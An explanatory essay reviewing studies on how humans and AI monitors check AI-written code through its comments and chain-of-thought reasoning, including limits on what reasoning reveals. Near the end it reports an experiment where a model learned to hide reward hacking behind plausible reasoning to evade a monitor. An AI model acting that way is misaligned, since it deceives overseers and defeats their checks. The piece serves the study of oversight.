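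Comments that left something out may have done harm. For example, one assertion required the result to be sorted and free of repeats, but the comment didn't mention repeats. With comments like this, the odds of a correct judgment were 0.58 times the odds with an exact comment. Accuracy was 54.3% with an incomplete comment and 62.7% with no comment, although the researchers call that comparison anecdotal. Yet people's average confidence was higher with an incomplete comment (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99).

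The paper's abstract attributes the loss of accuracy to low-quality explanations in general, but the significant difference was for incomplete ones (p = 0.037, not far below the usual cutoff of 0.05). Incomplete comments are probably the most common kind in code plans. For example, "Refund shipping on late orders" is incomplete because it omits the 10-day limit.

Ten more programmers thought aloud while they judged five assertions each, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 judgments, they read the English first and then looked at the code to confirm it. They did better when they could match each condition in the English with a piece of the assertion. When they decided an assertion was wrong, they had usually tried a specific input that would break it. Intuition was much less reliable, and 7 of the 12 judgments that involved it were wrong.

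Trying a specific input, such as an order exactly 10 days late, takes effort. In the main study, people who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who missed it spent 97. Experience and skill in Python did not predict accuracy.

### Accurate explanations of hidden code

A manager who can't read Python has to rely on an English explanation of the code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied ten marketing and sales staff in that position. A language model wrote code to analyze 27 weeks of data from an imaginary TV company, then explained its methods and results. The participants saw the explanations but not the code. The researchers had checked each explanation and corrected it where necessary, so false descriptions, which models often write, can't account for what the participants missed.

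The researchers also tried hard to make people careful. Every task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, the participants didn't reliably find any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. One task was to explain sudden peaks in sales. Most participants didn't notice that the analysis had ignored holidays, although noticing this takes no technical knowledge. They were better at spotting wrong steps than omitted ones.

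Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 new participants. They split every explanation into clearly separated steps, and for half of each person's tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. One task asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Of the original 10 participants, 5 had noticed this. In the new group, 8 of the 9 who saw the steps without alternatives noticed it, compared with 4 of the 9 who also saw alternatives.

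Clear steps made a big difference only for this flaw. The groups were so small that the improvement could easily be due to chance, and the second survey used newly generated answers, so more than the layout had changed. People who also saw the alternatives found the most flaws in four of the eight tasks. In three others, they found fewer than people who saw only the steps, perhaps because technical alternatives drew their attention away from simple mistakes.

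No group in the study read the code, so the study doesn't show whether reading it would have helped. But the results suggest that someone who reads only the comments can miss an error even when the comments are accurate. Suppose an agent's comments correctly described a loop that refunded shipping on late orders. A manager might approve the loop without noticing that it made no exception for customers who had already received a refund.

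### Accepting more, and rejecting the wrong things

Comments can also change how much of a model's work people accept. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers try to solve a problem in JavaScript, then gave them a ChatGPT solution, with or without comments, to use as they liked. The programmers' final code, excluding comments, was more similar to ChatGPT's when its solution had comments, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was similar for novices and experts.

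All of ChatGPT's solutions were correct, so using more of them was sensible, but the study can't show whether comments would also lead people to accept more bad code. Virk and Liu cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations were wrong. Li and colleagues advise makers of coding tools to include comments because they encourage adoption. This is reasonable advice for selling a product, but greater acceptance helps oversight only if it favors good code.

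Reviewers can also reject correct code. In a study of Faithful Chain-of-Thought, Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate commented programs that had all produced the correct answer. At least three people rated each program, and the researchers took the majority view. Raters had to know the programming language, though raters of Datalog programs needed to know Scala instead. The researchers rated the robot plans themselves.

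| Task | Fully correct (%) | Fault in the comments (%) | Fault in the code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports sentences | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot errands | 94.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Math problems | 92.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Family relationships | 88.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Dates | 87.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| General knowledge | 66.7 | 30.3 | 3.0 |

(In the remaining cases, the raters found the question flawed or were confused.)

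The researchers then examined the rejected programs from the three tasks with the lowest ratings. The raters had apparently been wrong about 8.3% of the general-knowledge programs they rejected, 41.7% of the date programs, and all of the family programs. For the date programs, some raters wrongly thought that the code misused a Python library, and others objected that there was a better way to get the answer. For the family programs, they had noticed real ambiguities, such as that a child's grandmother may be a parent's mother-in-law, so it seems harsh to count those rejections as mistakes.

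Since every program had reached the right answer, these ratings don't measure how well people find the cause of a wrong one. In the same paper, Lyu and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers to grade-school math problems by cause, which suggests how often comments would reveal the error. In 49 of them, the model had already written the wrong question in a comment, which even a user who can't program might spot. In another 24, the comment was right but the code below it was wrong, so someone who read only the comments would miss the mistake.

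In 12 more, the model had misunderstood a detail of the problem. In one problem, Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats donuts. The task is to find the difference in his weight between the two options after five weeks. The program computes a loss of 6.25 pounds and a gain of 8.75, then subtracts the loss from the gain and gets 2.5. The right answer is 15, because the changes go in opposite directions. A reviewer could compare every comment with its code and find nothing wrong, because each comment is a sensible question and subtraction looks like the right way to find a difference.

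### Displays that helped

Other ways of presenting a model's work have had better results. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people who read a model's reasoning as ordinary text identified the exact wrong step 66.1% of the time, while those who explored it as an interactive graph did so 85.2% of the time. The interactive formats also saved time. Features such as playback controls and a problem summary let people focus on the relevant steps instead of reading everything.

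*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a similar tool that links each conclusion to its premises, highlights suspected errors and shows which later steps they affect. A reader can click on a suspect step to see what may have gone wrong.

Virk and Liu point to related findings that visual editors showing a program as connected blocks have helped people diagnose problems in code, as have spreadsheets that break AI-generated code into extra columns. For the refund program, such columns could show how late each order was, whether it qualified and what the customer would receive. As with a dry run, a manager would see a $60 refund next to a $5 shipping charge without reading any code. The comment can't show these amounts because the model writes it before the program has calculated them.

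Many people who use AI at work check the results first. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) reports how 18 people who make data visualizations verify a model's output. Eight look for visible errors, five spot-check some of the data, and five check statistics such as the highest and lowest values. Four run the code and two read through it, but only one asks the model for an explanation.

Ordinary comments have helped in some experiments too, mainly ones that measured understanding. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people understood code faster and more accurately when it had comments. Kaufman and colleagues cite another in which comments giving information such as the code's purpose made the code more readable but didn't necessarily improve comprehension.

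Someone learning what a program does can usually trust its comments, but a reviewer looking for errors has to doubt them. Kaufman and colleagues also mention a study in which annotations with formally verified assertions improved understanding. These annotations are a more promising model for code plans, because a computer has already proved that they are true of the code. The reviewer then only has to decide whether the code should behave that way.

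### What a monitor gains from reasoning

A language model can also act as the monitor, and it can read far more traces than a person can. Monitors in OpenAI's December 2025 evaluation did better when they could read the chain of thought as well as the actions. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as very useful in some settings and unreliable in others.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) gives part of the reason mathematically. In the paper, X is the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the output, and Y the property the monitor is looking for. We can apply this to comments by letting X be the manager's request, Z the comment, O the code below it, and Y whether that code pays too much.

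The researchers compare the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning with the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. The gain in accuracy from the reasoning, δ, is never negative, and it has an upper limit:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

I(Y; Z | X) is the mutual information between the property and the reasoning, given the prompt. It measures how much a monitor can learn about the property from the reasoning that it couldn't learn from the prompt. If it is zero, reading the reasoning doesn't help.

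Suppose half of the programs an agent writes for the same request refund too much. A monitor that sees only the request has to guess whether a program is correct, so it is right 50% of the time. If the agent writes "Refund shipping on orders more than 10 days late" above every program, a monitor that also reads the comment is still right 50% of the time. If the agent instead writes "at least 10 days" above every bad program and "more than 10 days" above every good one, the monitor can be right every time.

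Most comments would be somewhere in between. If a set of comments carried 0.005 nats of information about overpayment, for example, no monitor could use them to raise its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, since √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1. (A nat is a unit of information, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69.)

A comment can also be informative about the program without helping the monitor. Anwar and colleagues split the information into two parts:

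I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is the information the reasoning gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. On the right, I(Y; Z | X) is the part about the property, and I(O; Z | Y, X) is the rest. If a comment reveals that the program will use a loop, but good and bad programs use loops equally often, all of the comment's information is in the last term. So a useful trace must contain information about the output, but that alone doesn't make it useful.

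This weakens the argument that hard tasks make models easier to monitor. Text that a model needs for a task must contain information about the output, but it may contain nothing about the misconduct the monitor is meant to detect.

In the same setup, whether the program pays too much depends only on the request and the code, so a perfect monitor that had both would gain nothing from the comments. Comments can help a monitor that has to decide before the code exists, or one that can't fully work out what the code does, such as any person reading a long program. They might also help with questions that the code doesn't settle, such as whether an overpayment was deliberate, although the reasons given in the comments may be inaccurate.

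Real monitors fall short of the ideal when they fail to understand the reasoning, or when they understand it but misjudge the property. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgment to be the larger problem with current models, which aren't very good at hiding messages in their text. Comments can sway model reviewers, and so can other text around a program, such as the claims about its author and earlier verdicts tested in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

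Training can make written reasoning misleading. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on hard math problems with a scoring system that accepted any negative number as correct. A monitor read the model's reasoning and lowered the model's reward when it found signs of cheating. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a negative answer. When the researchers also rewarded reasoning that was informative about the output, the model cheated less and its reasoning became more transparent.

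*Monitorability Is Trainable* also reports that training models to keep such information in their reasoning helped monitors predict the models' behavior on three safety benchmarks. Developers could perhaps train models to write more informative comments in the same way, but comments that explain the code better might not reveal any more about the model's reasons for writing it.

### Who gets to see the reasoning

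In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored the reasoning of five models on difficult tasks that the models had solved. The scores measured legibility, which is whether a person could follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) |
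|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

These scores are very high, but they are Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of what people could follow. They also don't show whether the reasoning was faithful, which Emmons and colleagues treat as a separate question. The comment "Refund shipping on late orders" would score well on legibility but badly on coverage, since a reader couldn't tell from it which orders count as late.

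Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored the models' internal reasoning, not the summaries that companies write for users. This limited them to models whose internal reasoning they could obtain, two of Google's own and three with downloadable weights.

The leading AI companies often show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full chain of thought. OpenAI did this when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Google and Anthropic both introduced summaries in May 2025. People who run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 themselves can read everything it writes.

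This also matters for regulation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists chain-of-thought monitorability among the mechanisms for governing AI systems once they are in use. An outside inspector who received only summaries would be in much the same position as a customer.

The code and its comments may be the most detailed record available to a reviewer who sees only a summary of the agent's reasoning, or none of it. The reviewer can check the code against the execution trace, but has little to compare with the reasons given in the comments.
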